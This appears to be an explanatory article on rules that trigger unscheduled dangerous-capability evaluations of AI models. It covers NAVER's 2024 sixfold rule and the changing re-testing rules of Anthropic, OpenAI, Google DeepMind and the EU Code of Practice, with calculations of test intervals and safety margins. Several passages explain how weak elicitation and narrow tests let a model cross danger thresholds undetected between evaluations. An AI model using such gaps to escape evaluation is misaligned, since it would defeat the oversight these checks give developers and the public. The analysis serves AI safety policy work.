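# Sixfold capability increases as triggers for unscheduled AI safety evaluations

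## What the sixfold trigger is and what it is for

A capability-jump trigger is a rule under which an AI developer runs an unscheduled safety evaluation of a model because it has become much more capable since its last evaluation. NAVER, the South Korean internet company that develops the HyperCLOVA X language models, adopted such a rule on June 17, 2024. Its AI Safety Framework (NAVER, 2024) set a goal of assessing the company's most advanced systems every three months for the risk of losing control over them, and sooner if their performance rose sixfold.

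Frontier safety frameworks are documents in which developers describe how they test for severe risks and what they do about them. Google DeepMind put a factor of six into its framework a month before NAVER did. NAVER dropped its rule in July 2026, when it issued a new framework that sets no factor by which capability must rise before an extra test is due.

### How developers build and test a model

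A developer builds a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of general data. Pretraining has traditionally used most of the computing power, or compute, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations. Post-training covers everything afterwards, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. Post-training can greatly change what a model can do with comparatively little compute, though developers have been using more compute for it.

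A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for instance by guiding someone through making a weapon, by breaking into computer networks or by escaping human control. Developers compare the result with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which their framework requires stronger safeguards. A low score means little unless the testers tried hard to get a high one, because a model with a clumsy prompt and no tools may fail at something it can do. This effort, called elicitation, involves writing better prompts, giving the model software tools and sometimes fine-tuning it on the kind of task in the test.

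Effective compute is the training compute that a fixed baseline method would have needed to match a model's performance. It accounts for differences in algorithms and data, which can make one model more capable than another trained with the same number of operations. If a developer finds a method that gets the same result with half the operations, a model trained that way has effective compute equal to twice its raw operation count.

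Evaluations are slow and expensive, largely because of elicitation. Specialists have to write the tasks, set up the tools, run the model on problems that may take it hours, and read through what it did. No developer can repeat all of that for every saved version of a model, so developers test at intervals. In between, they assume the current model is close enough to the last tested one for the old result to hold. A fixed schedule is a poor safeguard for that assumption, because a model may hardly change for a whole quarter, and then a new pretraining run may produce something far more capable two weeks after the last assessment. The trigger is meant to limit how far capability can rise between two evaluations, whatever the date.

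Because NAVER already tests quarterly, the sixfold clause would matter only if capability rose at least sixfold within three months. Gradual improvement is unlikely to be that fast, since a year at that pace would multiply capability by 6⁴, or roughly 1,300. A company could, however, reach the threshold in a single run by training a successor with ten times the compute of its present model.

### NAVER's rule, clause by clause

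The sixfold trigger applies only to loss of control, one of two categories into which NAVER sorted the severe risks of AI. The company defined loss of control as "severe disempowerment of the human species". The trigger and the three-month cycle are both part of NAVER's risk assessment scale for this category. For the other category, misuse, such as the development of biochemical weapons, NAVER used a matrix based on whether a system serves a general or a special purpose and how much it needs safety guardrails. The outcomes range from deployment with monitoring to no deployment. The matrix does not include how much the model has improved since its last test.

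In the Korean original, NAVER (2024) gave a reason for the split. It described misuse as a risk that exists regardless of how technically advanced a system is. It said some people expect loss of control to appear once systems become sophisticated enough, although NAVER did not think that this risk rises continuously with performance. The claim about misuse is hard to accept as it stands, because a model that cannot explain how to culture a pathogen is no help to someone who wants to do so, while a much more capable successor may be. NAVER did promise to look for misuse risks throughout a system's life, which might have caught such a change. But under the rule as written, a jump in capability that made a model newly useful to a weapon-maker would not have triggered an earlier test.

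It is also unclear which models the rule covered. NAVER distinguished "hyperscale", "frontier" and "future" AI. Only frontier systems, those with the highest capabilities that exist now or will exist soon, were on the three-month cycle. The English table lists the evaluation cycle for hyperscale systems as non-existent, and NAVER left the matter open for future systems. In a blog post of August 19, 2024, NAVER (2024) introduced its flagship, HyperCLOVA X, as a frontier model and, in the same sentence, as the third hyperscale generative model in the world. Depending on which label applied, the model was due for assessment every three months or not at all.

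In English, the clause takes effect when performance "is seen to have increased six times", but NAVER did not name anyone to watch for the increase. It did describe a chain of bodies for handling risks: a Future AI Center for working-level discussion, a risk management working group that decides what to bring to the board, and the board or its risk management committee for final decisions. None of them had the stated job of watching for a sixfold rise. In the softer Korean wording, NAVER *intends* to carry out a separate evaluation once it judges that the rise has happened.

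It is also unclear what the rise is measured from, since the Korean phrase means only "compared with before". Suppose a developer trains three models in a row, each with three times the compute of its predecessor. No single step reaches six, yet the last model has nine times the compute of the first. If "before" means the previous model, the trigger never fires. If it means the last fully evaluated model (usually called the reference model) and only the first of the three has been evaluated, the trigger fires on the third. The Korean table calls for a separate evaluation *every time* capability increases sixfold, which fits the second interpretation better but doesn't settle it. In its press release of the same day, NAVER promised an extra evaluation if capabilities "increase rapidly by more than six times", so a slow sixfold rise might not count.

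The largest gap is that NAVER did not define the quantity that must increase sixfold. The term is "performance" in the English framework and a word closer to "ability" or "capability" in the Korean text. On measurement, NAVER said only that performance usually grows with the size of a system, so the amount of computing can serve as an indicator. In a footnote to the table, it added that this means the computing used to train the system. The Korean wording is slightly firmer, in that approximate training compute may serve as the *yardstick*. Both versions permit this measure without requiring it, and NAVER mentioned no other.

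The definition of performance matters because a model trained with six times the compute does not score six times higher on a test. Suppose the last assessed model took 10²⁴ operations to train and answers 40 percent of the questions on a test correctly, while its successor took 6 × 10²⁴ operations and answers 50 percent correctly. The trigger fires if performance means training compute, but not if it means the test score, which has risen by a factor of only 1.25. A sixfold rise from 40 percent is impossible, since it would require a score of 240 percent. A score capped at 100 percent can rise sixfold only from a starting point below about 17 percent.

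Capability can also rise sharply while training compute barely changes. Suppose a developer leaves the pretrained model alone and improves its post-training, which adds a tenth to the total compute. On a hard set of tasks that require the model to act on its own, its success rate climbs from 2 percent to 12 percent. That is a sixfold increase on tasks that bear on loss of control, but a developer watching compute alone would wait until the next quarterly date to evaluate the model.

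NAVER probably meant compute. It is the only quantity the framework names, it has no upper limit, and a developer knows it before training begins, so the company could plan the evaluation in advance. However, raw compute misses gains from better algorithms and from much of post-training. Effective compute would capture some of these gains, but NAVER did not refer to it.

Even if the trigger had clearly been met, the assessment it required was rather undefined. NAVER listed no tests for loss of control, set no capability threshold and attached no consequence to a bad result, whereas its misuse matrix at least leads to decisions about deployment. Almost any review of a model could therefore pass as the promised assessment, which makes it hard to judge whether NAVER kept its word.

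### Relative triggers and fixed legal thresholds

A sixfold trigger differs from the compute thresholds in AI law, although both may count training operations. The trigger compares a model with the last one tested, and the level that sets it off rises after each evaluation, whereas a legal threshold is usually a fixed number. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its provider must notify the European Commission and take on further duties, including evaluating the model.

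Suppose a developer's last fully evaluated model took 2 × 10²⁴ operations. A sixfold trigger on raw compute fires at 1.2 × 10²⁵, just above the European line. Once the developer has tested a model of that size, the trigger moves to 7.2 × 10²⁵, and after another round to about 4.3 × 10²⁶. The European line does not move, and since every new model is already over it, it no longer helps decide when this developer should test again. If a small developer goes from 10²² to 6 × 10²² operations, the relative trigger fires even though the absolute threshold is still more than a hundred times higher.

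A fixed threshold is suited to deciding which models a law covers, and a relative trigger to deciding when a developer's earlier test results are out of date. An outsider can check a fixed threshold with one reasonable estimate of a model's training compute. To check a relative trigger, the outsider also needs an estimate for the reference model and has to know which model that was and when it was evaluated. Developers do not always publish this information.

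The relative trigger has its own weakness, because it relies on the previous evaluation being accurate. If poor elicitation made the reference model look harmless when it was already close to a capability threshold, a fivefold increase may take the next model past the threshold without triggering a test.

### NAVER's replacement of July 2026

NAVER published its AI Safety Framework 2.0 on July 7, 2026. NAVER (2026) refers to the 2024 framework as "ASF Beta" and now assesses the service people use rather than the model. The company gave three reasons for the change: it was building AI into its search, shopping and other services, and the same model can carry different risks depending on where it is used; its services had come to combine several models, some from outside the company; and South Korea's AI Basic Act had taken effect on January 22, 2026.

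The new framework sorts risks by who might suffer (users, members of society, the wider ecosystem of AI services) and by what is at stake (life and physical safety, economic value, freedom from unjust discrimination). A second matrix sets the safety measures. A service in one of the law's high-impact areas with a high expected impact gets an impact assessment before launch and continuing safety evaluations afterwards. A narrow service with low impact gets basic measures and later corrections. The framework has no sixfold rule, three-month cycle or category for loss of control. NAVER built the new taxonomy on the misuse half of the 2024 text. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, described the change as a move from a single performance-centred standard to one that also considers context, use cases and impact.

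This is partly reasonable, because a company that runs a service on another firm's model often does not know how much compute went into it, and so cannot use a multiple of that amount as a trigger. But NAVER still develops its own models, and the new framework has nothing for them that corresponds to the old schedule. The timing is also a little odd, because NAVER notes in the same document that AI services are starting to reason and act autonomously within limits that users set. It commits to examining new risks as they emerge, but sets no date or measurement that would require it to do so.

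It is not known whether NAVER ever ran a quarterly or a sixfold assessment. No published evaluation under the old rule has been found, and the 2024 framework did not commit the company to publishing any. NAVER has made other kinds of safety testing public. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs* reported harmlessness scores from April 2024, two months before the rule existed. NAVER's August 2024 blog post described adversarial testing of HyperCLOVA X in 14 areas, including hate speech, violence, factual errors and copyright infringement, none of which bears on human disempowerment. The latest publication is an AI Safety Progress Report from September 2026. 정's *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* says that it covers services under the new framework, with a list of 110 detailed risk items and a toolkit that rates answers for harmfulness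 and usability.

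## What developers' frameworks say about when to test again

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a numeric rule for repeat testing between September 2023 and May 2024, shortly before NAVER adopted its own. Anthropic's rule called for new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, OpenAI's after a twofold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold increase. All three companies have since replaced these numbers with rules that depend mostly on their own judgement of whether a model has changed enough to need another assessment, although Anthropic has kept a fixed reporting cycle.

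### The original multiples

The earliest rule came from Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective September 19, 2023. Anthropic committed to testing its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even partway through a training run. It also committed to testing every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning, tools and similar improvements.

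Anthropic had defined a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter security and deployment measures for more dangerous models, and promised to pause training before a model became too dangerous for the measures in place. It therefore had to know how capable a model was during training. Anthropic expected this to be difficult, because developers train models in discrete sizes and a serious evaluation takes time and probably some fine-tuning. A model could pass a dangerous level between two tests, so Anthropic's rule of testing at every fourfold increase limited how far past that level it could get. Anthropic also designed its tests to give early warning, with a safety margin of about sixfold, separate from the fourfold interval between tests.

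A model is hard to test partway through training because it has not yet had the later stages of fine-tuning and may fail at tasks that the finished model will manage. Anthropic promised to do some fine-tuning on such models before testing them, and said it might move to full fine-tuning at higher safety levels. To save effort, it allowed for staged testing, in which evaluators start with simple tests, such as multiple-choice questions, and move to harder ones only if the model does well. It also thought that higher levels of risk might call for more frequent testing, for example at every doubling of effective compute.

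OpenAI set the shortest interval in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023. It committed to running evaluations as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. It set no calendar interval. The doubling rule was a minimum, and OpenAI had to judge whether smaller changes also called for testing. The breakthrough rule overlaps with the compute rule, since effective compute already counts better algorithms. It would still be useful just after a breakthrough, when researchers know that a new method works but have not yet measured how much compute it saves.

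In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind said it was "aiming" to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, the multiple NAVER also chose, and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. This was a weaker commitment than Anthropic's, since a company can miss an aim without breaking a promise. Google DeepMind also planned to have the framework in operation only by early 2025, so for most of the time that the sixfold rule was on paper, the company had not yet committed to applying it. "Three months of fine-tuning progress" could mean either three calendar months or as much improvement as fine-tuning usually brings in three months, which a productive team might achieve in six weeks.

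The number of tests depends heavily on the multiple. Suppose a training run takes a model to 40 times the effective compute of the last model tested, and the developer tests it each time effective compute grows by the framework's multiple. Under OpenAI's rule, the developer would test at about 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times the starting level, under Anthropic's at 4 and 16, and under Google DeepMind's at 6 and 36. Anthropic's quarterly clause would add a test if the run lasted more than three months.

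The developers agreed more closely on the stages at which to test. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of the three companies' policies by the AI safety non-profit METR, found that they typically planned evaluations during training and before and after deployment.

### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic kept its number longer than the other two companies, but changed how it worked. Under version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), in force from October 15 of that year, a model first went through a preliminary assessment. It needed a comprehensive assessment only if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo one. Anthropic defined the phrase by two conditions, either of which was enough:

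- a rise of at least fourfold in effective compute, judged on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks;
- six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could order a comprehensive assessment even if neither condition applied. Otherwise, the model needed no further testing.

Under this wording, the reference model is the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment, so a series of small steps eventually adds up to a trigger. NAVER left this point open. Anthropic also said it counted the six months by the calendar because it had no metric for the effect of post-training improvements. However, it promised only to run preliminary assessments "routinely", without saying how often, and a fourfold rise can go unnoticed until someone measures it.

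The six-month interval replaced the three-month interval in version 1.0. In the change log, Anthropic said the quarterly pace had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. In an October 2024 entry on the web page that records the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that it had completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and said the delay had allowed its teams to improve their elicitation. It also admitted that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best, or prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

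The explanation is plausible, since a rushed test that underrates a model also gives the next comparison a misleading baseline. But a three-day delay is a weak reason to double the interval. Anthropic could have kept a brief quarterly check alongside a longer assessment every six months. The preliminary assessments might have served as the quarterly check if they had come with dates.

At the usual pace of progress, the six-month clause would probably have triggered a new test before the fourfold clause did. Anthropic estimated in its 2024 policy that the compute used to train frontier models had grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, and that better algorithms contributed roughly a further 2.8-fold a year. Combined growth was therefore about 11.8-fold a year, at which rate a fourfold rise takes just under seven months. The fourfold clause would apply first only if progress sped up or Anthropic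 made a large jump in a single training run.

If a model fell just below a capability threshold, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could also shorten the interval by limiting further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. If a model needed better security than Anthropic could yet provide, the company would monitor the pretraining of any new model and pause it once its effective compute matched that of the restricted model.

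Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold and six-month conditions in May 2025. Anthropic dropped them on February 24, 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no multiple for deciding when to test. Instead, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. Between reports, it must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than any in the latest Risk Report. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significant risks beyond those of its public models.

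These duties require Anthropic to publish an analysis rather than run an evaluation. A Risk Report must present the evidence about each model's capabilities, including evaluations, so Anthropic still tests its models, but no measured rise in capability determines when. Anthropic has also dropped its promise to test partway through training. If a model reached ten times its predecessor's effective compute during a run, the rise alone would not oblige Anthropic to act until it deployed the model. For internal models, the 30 days start when Anthropic makes its own determination, so a slow decision postpones the deadline.

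In May 2026, Anthropic refined the rules for extra analyses in version 3.3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company compares a newly released model with every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, whether in a Risk Report, a system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and safety) or elsewhere. Version 3.0 limited the comparison to models in the latest Risk Report.

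The difference can determine whether an extra analysis is required. Suppose Anthropic covers model A in a Risk Report, releases model B a month later with an analysis in its system card, and then releases model C, which is slightly better than B but far better than A. C requires an extra analysis under version 3.0 but not under version 3.4, because B now counts as a reference. This spares the company some repetition, but it relies heavily on the analysis of B, which may have been brief.

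Anthropic still uses some multiples, but to help judge whether AI has become dangerous rather than to decide when to run the next test. Version 3.4 of its framework has a capability threshold for AI that automates AI research, which can be reached if the rate of AI progress doubles. As an illustration, Anthropic describes effective compute growing 81-fold in a year rather than 9-fold.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, lists the three-to-six-month cycle among the new policy's commitments. The cycle differs in this from the goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap, which the company does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows the cycle in operation. One limitation Anthropic lists for its assessment is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, which is the problem a capability-jump trigger addresses.

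### What replaced OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's numbers

OpenAI dropped the doubling rule in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The new version applied to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks existing safeguards did not cover. Its examples included every frontier model OpenAI planned to release, agents that substantially advanced the frontier of capability, and minor updates that turned out to be unexpectedly capable.

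The example of minor updates raises a difficulty, because OpenAI must already have tested an update in some way to learn that it is unexpectedly capable. Under the 2023 rule, a doubling of effective compute would have prompted that test whether or not anyone expected a surprise. Version 2 also ties assessment more closely to deployment, whereas the doubling could occur in the middle of training. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of 2026 also bears on its present duties.

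Google DeepMind's sixfold rule lasted about nine months. Version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, dropped both the sixfold threshold and the three-month clause. The company instead intended to regularly evaluate its most powerful models and any that might show an exceptional increase in capability. Version 3.0, from September 2025, did not restore the sixfold threshold.

Version 3.1, from April 2026, has a more definite procedure. After a post-training run, Google carries out a "material capability change assessment", which has no numerical threshold for a material change. If the model's capabilities have changed materially, Google does a full assessment; otherwise, it can continue to rely on the earlier one.

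In this way, Google checks for the post-training gains that a trigger based on raw compute misses. The weakness is that evaluators must judge what counts as material, and two of them could disagree about the same result, such as a rise from 20 to 30 percent on a test of computer hacking. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework had a similar two-stage design but used a numerical threshold to decide.

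### The European Code of Practice and METR's template

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers the models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Developers who sign it write their own frameworks, in which they describe and justify the "trigger points" at which they will run lighter evaluations during a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute or stage of development, among other things, but the Code does not specify a multiple, such as a sixfold increase.

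The timing is firmer once a model is on the market. Each signatory gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reason to think the explanation no longer holds, for example because further post-training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use have materially changed what the model can do. For its most capable models on the market, it must update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model whose capabilities have not changed.

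A signatory could therefore write a sixfold trigger into its framework, and would have to justify the number. At least one outside body would know what the company had promised and could ask about it, even if the public never saw the measurements.

METR (2025) provides a template for such a framework, with example wording and blank sections for the developer to fill in. The template, last updated on August 13, 2025, has sections on the timing of risk assessment, estimated timelines to higher tiers of risk, and "similarly safe or safer models". METR notes that the template does not necessarily represent the organisation's view of an ideal framework.

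The idea of a similarly safe model reverses the burden of proof in a capability-jump trigger. If a developer has to show that a new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, unclear cases lead to more testing.

### The rules side by side

The table lists each developer's main rules in date order. The timing column includes fixed intervals and events, such as a new deployment, that call for an assessment regardless of any multiple.

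| Developer and version | Date | Tracked quantity | Multiple | Timing clause | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 | September 2023 | Effective compute | 4x, also mid-training | Every three months | Replaced October 2024 |
| Anthropic, 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 | Effective compute on risk-relevant tests | 4x | Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation | Replaced February 2026 |
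| Anthropic, 3.0 to 3.4 | February 2026 | Whether a model is "significantly more capable" | None | Risk Report every three to six months | Version 3.4 in force since July 2026 |
| OpenAI, beta | December 2023 | Effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | More than 2x | None | Replaced April 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2 | April 2025 | Plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold | None | New or updated deployments | Followed by a Frontier Governance Framework in 2026 |
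| Google DeepMind, 1.0 | May 2024 | Effective compute | 6x, as an aim | Every three months of fine-tuning progress | Dropped by February 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 | April 2026 | Material change in capability | None | After post-training runs | Replaced version 3.0 |
| NAVER, 2024 framework | June 2024 | "Performance", undefined | 6x | Every three months | Replaced July 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Trigger points that each signatory chooses | None | Report updates at least every six months for the most capable models | Voluntary |

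### Numbers or judgement

The increase in effective compute roughly indicates how much better a model has become in general, but a safety evaluator wants to know whether it can now do something dangerous, and general and dangerous abilities don't always increase together. A developer might quadruple effective compute with data that mostly improves translation, which would trigger an expensive evaluation for little benefit. A little added training on laboratory protocols would not trigger an evaluation, but it could make the model more useful to someone building a weapon. Evaluators could do better in both cases if they were free to look at what has changed.

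Anthropic made a related argument in 2024 when it removed several other numbers from its policy, including the sixfold safety margin. It had found that specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and it did not think the science of evaluation was mature enough to say exactly how large a margin it needed. In version 3.0, Anthropic went further and said it could not specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a risk threshold. It is hard to set in advance the score that should trigger a test if the company does not yet know what the right test is.

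Anthropic was able to identify its lapses in 2024 because its first policy was so specific. When it reviewed its first year under that policy, it found the three-day delay and saw that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain around the sixfold margin. A similar review today could establish whether a Risk Report came out on time. But if Anthropic had decided that a new model was not significantly more capable than its predecessors, reviewers would have no agreed standard for calling that decision a breach. Under version 3.4, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but the review does not cover whether its substantive decisions were right.

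Relying on judgement also leaves the decision with people who have reasons to avoid the test. A full evaluation takes specialists' time and may delay a release, and under Google's version 3.1 it becomes necessary only if the company itself concludes that the change was material. A number that a company fixed before it knew the results is harder to interpret in the company's favour. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. In the same month, it wrote that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached one capability threshold had required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

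Outsiders can't easily check a threshold set in effective compute, which weakens the usual argument for numerical triggers. They can sometimes estimate raw training compute, but effective compute also depends on a company's private data and algorithms. Nobody outside Anthropic could have said with confidence whether a new Claude model stood at 3.5 or 4.5 times the reference. Even the external reviewers of its Risk Reports, who see nearly complete versions, may not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Unless a developer publishes its measurements, it is mainly the developer's own staff and board, and any auditor with access, who can check whether a model has crossed the threshold. The public can more easily check whether the developer has followed the calendar clause.

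Numbers also need interpretation. Anthropic called the definition of its own three-month interval ambiguous. Since February 2026, it has also twice revised the criterion for its automated-research threshold, a doubling of AI progress, and in July it said the threshold had proven difficult to put into practice.

A rule based on judgement is easier to check if it names a specific model for comparison. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. "Clearly" sets no numerical threshold, but an outsider can compare the two models' public test scores and object if no report appears. This is harder when a new model is compared with every model the company has analysed so far, because the comparison changes with each release.

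Of the rules in the table, Anthropic's version 2.0 combined the two approaches best. The fourfold rise and the six-month limit were minimum requirements, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could order an additional assessment but had no stated power to waive a required one. Someone designing a trigger now could keep that arrangement and adopt the starting point of Google's version 3.1, so that after every post-training run the developer measures the model against the last fully evaluated one. A full evaluation would be due if the rise reached the set multiple, and evaluators could still ask for one below that level because of something they saw. The developer would also need to publish the name of the reference model, the date of its evaluation and the measured rise. Otherwise, outsiders could check little more than whether it met the time limit.

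## How large the multiple should be, and how much safety margin it needs

A model keeps improving between evaluations, so evaluators have to raise the alarm before it becomes dangerous. The multiple limits how much the model can improve before the next evaluation, and the safety margin sets how early evaluators raise the alarm. A developer has to choose the two together, because a larger multiple means less frequent testing and therefore requires a larger margin.

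### How the two numbers fit together

Let *k* be the multiple and *b* the safety margin, both in terms of effective compute, and suppose that a model reaches the capability threshold at 100 units. The alert threshold is then 100/*b*. In the worst case, the evaluators test a model just below the alert threshold, find nothing wrong and let training continue. They test again once effective compute has grown by a factor of *k*, to 100 × *k*/*b*. That must not exceed 100, so *k* can be no larger than *b*. At this second test, the model can still grow by a factor of *b*/*k* before it reaches the capability threshold.

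With a sixfold margin, the alert threshold is 16.7 units. Under the fourfold interval that Anthropic adopted in 2023, the next test comes at 66.7 units at the latest, which leaves room for 1.5-fold growth. Anthropic made the margin larger than the interval "so model training can continue safely while evaluations take place". A twofold interval would put the next test at 33.3 units at the latest and leave room for threefold growth.

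On its stated figures, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 left no room. Google aimed to test at every sixfold increase, using warning tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within sixfold of the critical level. A model that narrowly failed those tests could therefore be one sixfold increase from the critical level, and the next test would come at 100 units, just as the model reached that level. The word "before" may mean that the margin was larger than sixfold. If models passed at an eighth of the critical level, the next test would come at 75 units. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, read the margin as "at least 6x", but Google did not say how much larger it might be. Google would have needed a ninefold margin to match Anthropic's 1.5-fold room.

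A margin equal to the interval can still work if the developer stops training during each evaluation and the tests are accurate. Google said it would pause development or deployment, or add protocols such as more precise tests, if a model passed the warning tests before safeguards were ready. But its framework did not require a halt during the evaluations themselves.

Accuracy is harder to ensure. Suppose weak elicitation makes a model's effective compute appear to be half its real value. A model at 33.3 units then appears to be at 16.7 and narrowly avoids the alert. After another fourfold increase it is at 133 units, well past the danger point. The margin must therefore be at least the product of the interval, the growth during the evaluation, and the factor by which the tests underestimate the model's effective compute. With a fourfold interval, 1.5-fold growth and a twofold underestimate,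 the developer needs a margin of 12, and shortening the interval to twofold reduces this to 6.

Halving the interval therefore gives the same protection as doubling the margin. For higher levels of risk, Anthropic suggested a twofold interval, with a more conservative margin as the alternative.

Tests can also miss a dangerous ability because none of them tests for it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically. It places tests on a single scale of danger and estimates a system's level as the highest level that any test detects. If the system's true level is *y*, the alert threshold is *a*, and the tests have a constant sensitivity *r* between those levels, the chance of detecting that the system has crossed the threshold is 1 − e^(−*r*(*y* − *a*)). This chance is close to zero just above the threshold and rises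 as the system moves further past it, so detection lags behind the crossing.

Suppose that danger rises by one unit with each doubling of effective compute and that *r* is 1. A model at twice the alert threshold then has a 63 percent chance of triggering the alert, and one at four times the threshold has an 86 percent chance. With a fourfold interval between tests, about one worst-case model in seven would go undetected, and the next test would come at 16 times the alert threshold, far beyond a sixfold margin. This value of *r* is only illustrative, and Bova and colleagues accept that evaluators will usually find *r* hard to measure. Based on their simulations, they recommend dividing effort between tests for severe dangers and tests close to the current estimated frontier, because this limits how long a crossing can go unnoticed.

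### What each multiple means in months

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a research institute's dashboard of industry growth, the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. For the period since 2020, Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. Better algorithms add to this growth. If they contribute a further threefold to sixfold a year, effective compute grows between 15-fold and 30-fold a year. The threefold figure is close to an estimate cited in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months.

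The table combines these rates with the worst case above, again with a sixfold margin and danger at 100 units. The last column shows how long it takes to reach the same multiple if a developer counts only raw training compute.

| Multiple | Next test at worst | Room left | Time at 15x to 30x a year | Time on raw compute at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 33.3 units | 3x | 2.4 to 3.1 months | 5.2 months |
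| 4x | 66.7 units | 1.5x | 4.9 to 6.1 months | 10.3 months |
| 6x | 100 units | None | 6.3 to 7.9 months | 13.4 months |

At these rates, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.0 to 2.3 in a quarter. Even at the 81-fold annual growth that Anthropic has used to illustrate a doubled pace of AI progress, it would only triple. NAVER's quarterly assessment would therefore normally have come due well before the sixfold trigger was reached. If the company tracked raw compute, four quarterly assessments would have come due first.

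The months in the table will change if growth rates change. Epoch AI expects that the leading developers may take a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years, after which their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half the rate of frontier training compute. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate while algorithms still improved threefold a year, a sixfold rise would take nearly 11 months.

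If progress speeds up, a fixed schedule allows more growth between tests, whereas a multiple in effective compute would bring tests closer together, provided that someone measured effective compute often enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that general capability will rise fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort. It does not assume the same about calendar time, because AI that automates research could greatly speed up all progress.

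### Why capability arrives in steps

Annual growth rates average over many models. A single developer's progress is less even, because the developer may spend a year or more improving one pretrained model and then replace it with a much larger one. If a developer starts a new pretraining run every 18 months and keeps up with fivefold annual growth in training compute, each run has to use about 11 times as much as the last. That is enough to set off a twofold, fourfold or sixfold trigger, even before counting better algorithms.

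Google estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the amount of training data, so if a developer increases both by the same factor, sixfold compute means about 2.4 times as much of each.

Since a new generation sets off all three triggers, the choice between them matters mainly during the training run. Suppose the reference model is just below the alert threshold, at 16.7 units, and its successor trains at constant speed for 100 days to reach ten times that level. For simplicity, assume a partly trained model is equivalent to a finished one with the same compute. The new model crosses the danger point on day 60. A twofold rule requires tests on days 20, 40 and 80, a fourfold rule on day 40, and a sixfold rule on day 60.

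If an evaluation takes three weeks, the fourfold rule produces its result on day 61, one day too late, while the twofold rule produces its first result on day 41. The 1.5-fold margin in Anthropic's scheme would last six to eight weeks on the annual trend, but it lasts 20 days in this run. A developer designing a trigger should therefore calculate the margin from the speed of its largest planned run, because using the industry's average growth would make the margin too small.

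The problem is worse for a developer that tests only finished models. In this example, the actual interval between its tests is tenfold, regardless of the multiple in its policy, so a sixfold margin is too small.

### What more frequent testing costs

If effective compute grows 15-fold to 30-fold a year, a twofold rule requires about four or five rounds of evaluation a year, a fourfold rule about two, and a sixfold rule between one and a half and two. Moving from a twofold to a fourfold rule therefore saves a great deal of specialists' time, but moving from fourfold to sixfold saves only about half a round a year. If the safety margin is also sixfold, that second move uses up all that is left of it. On these figures, a sixfold rule is hard to justify as a way of saving labour.

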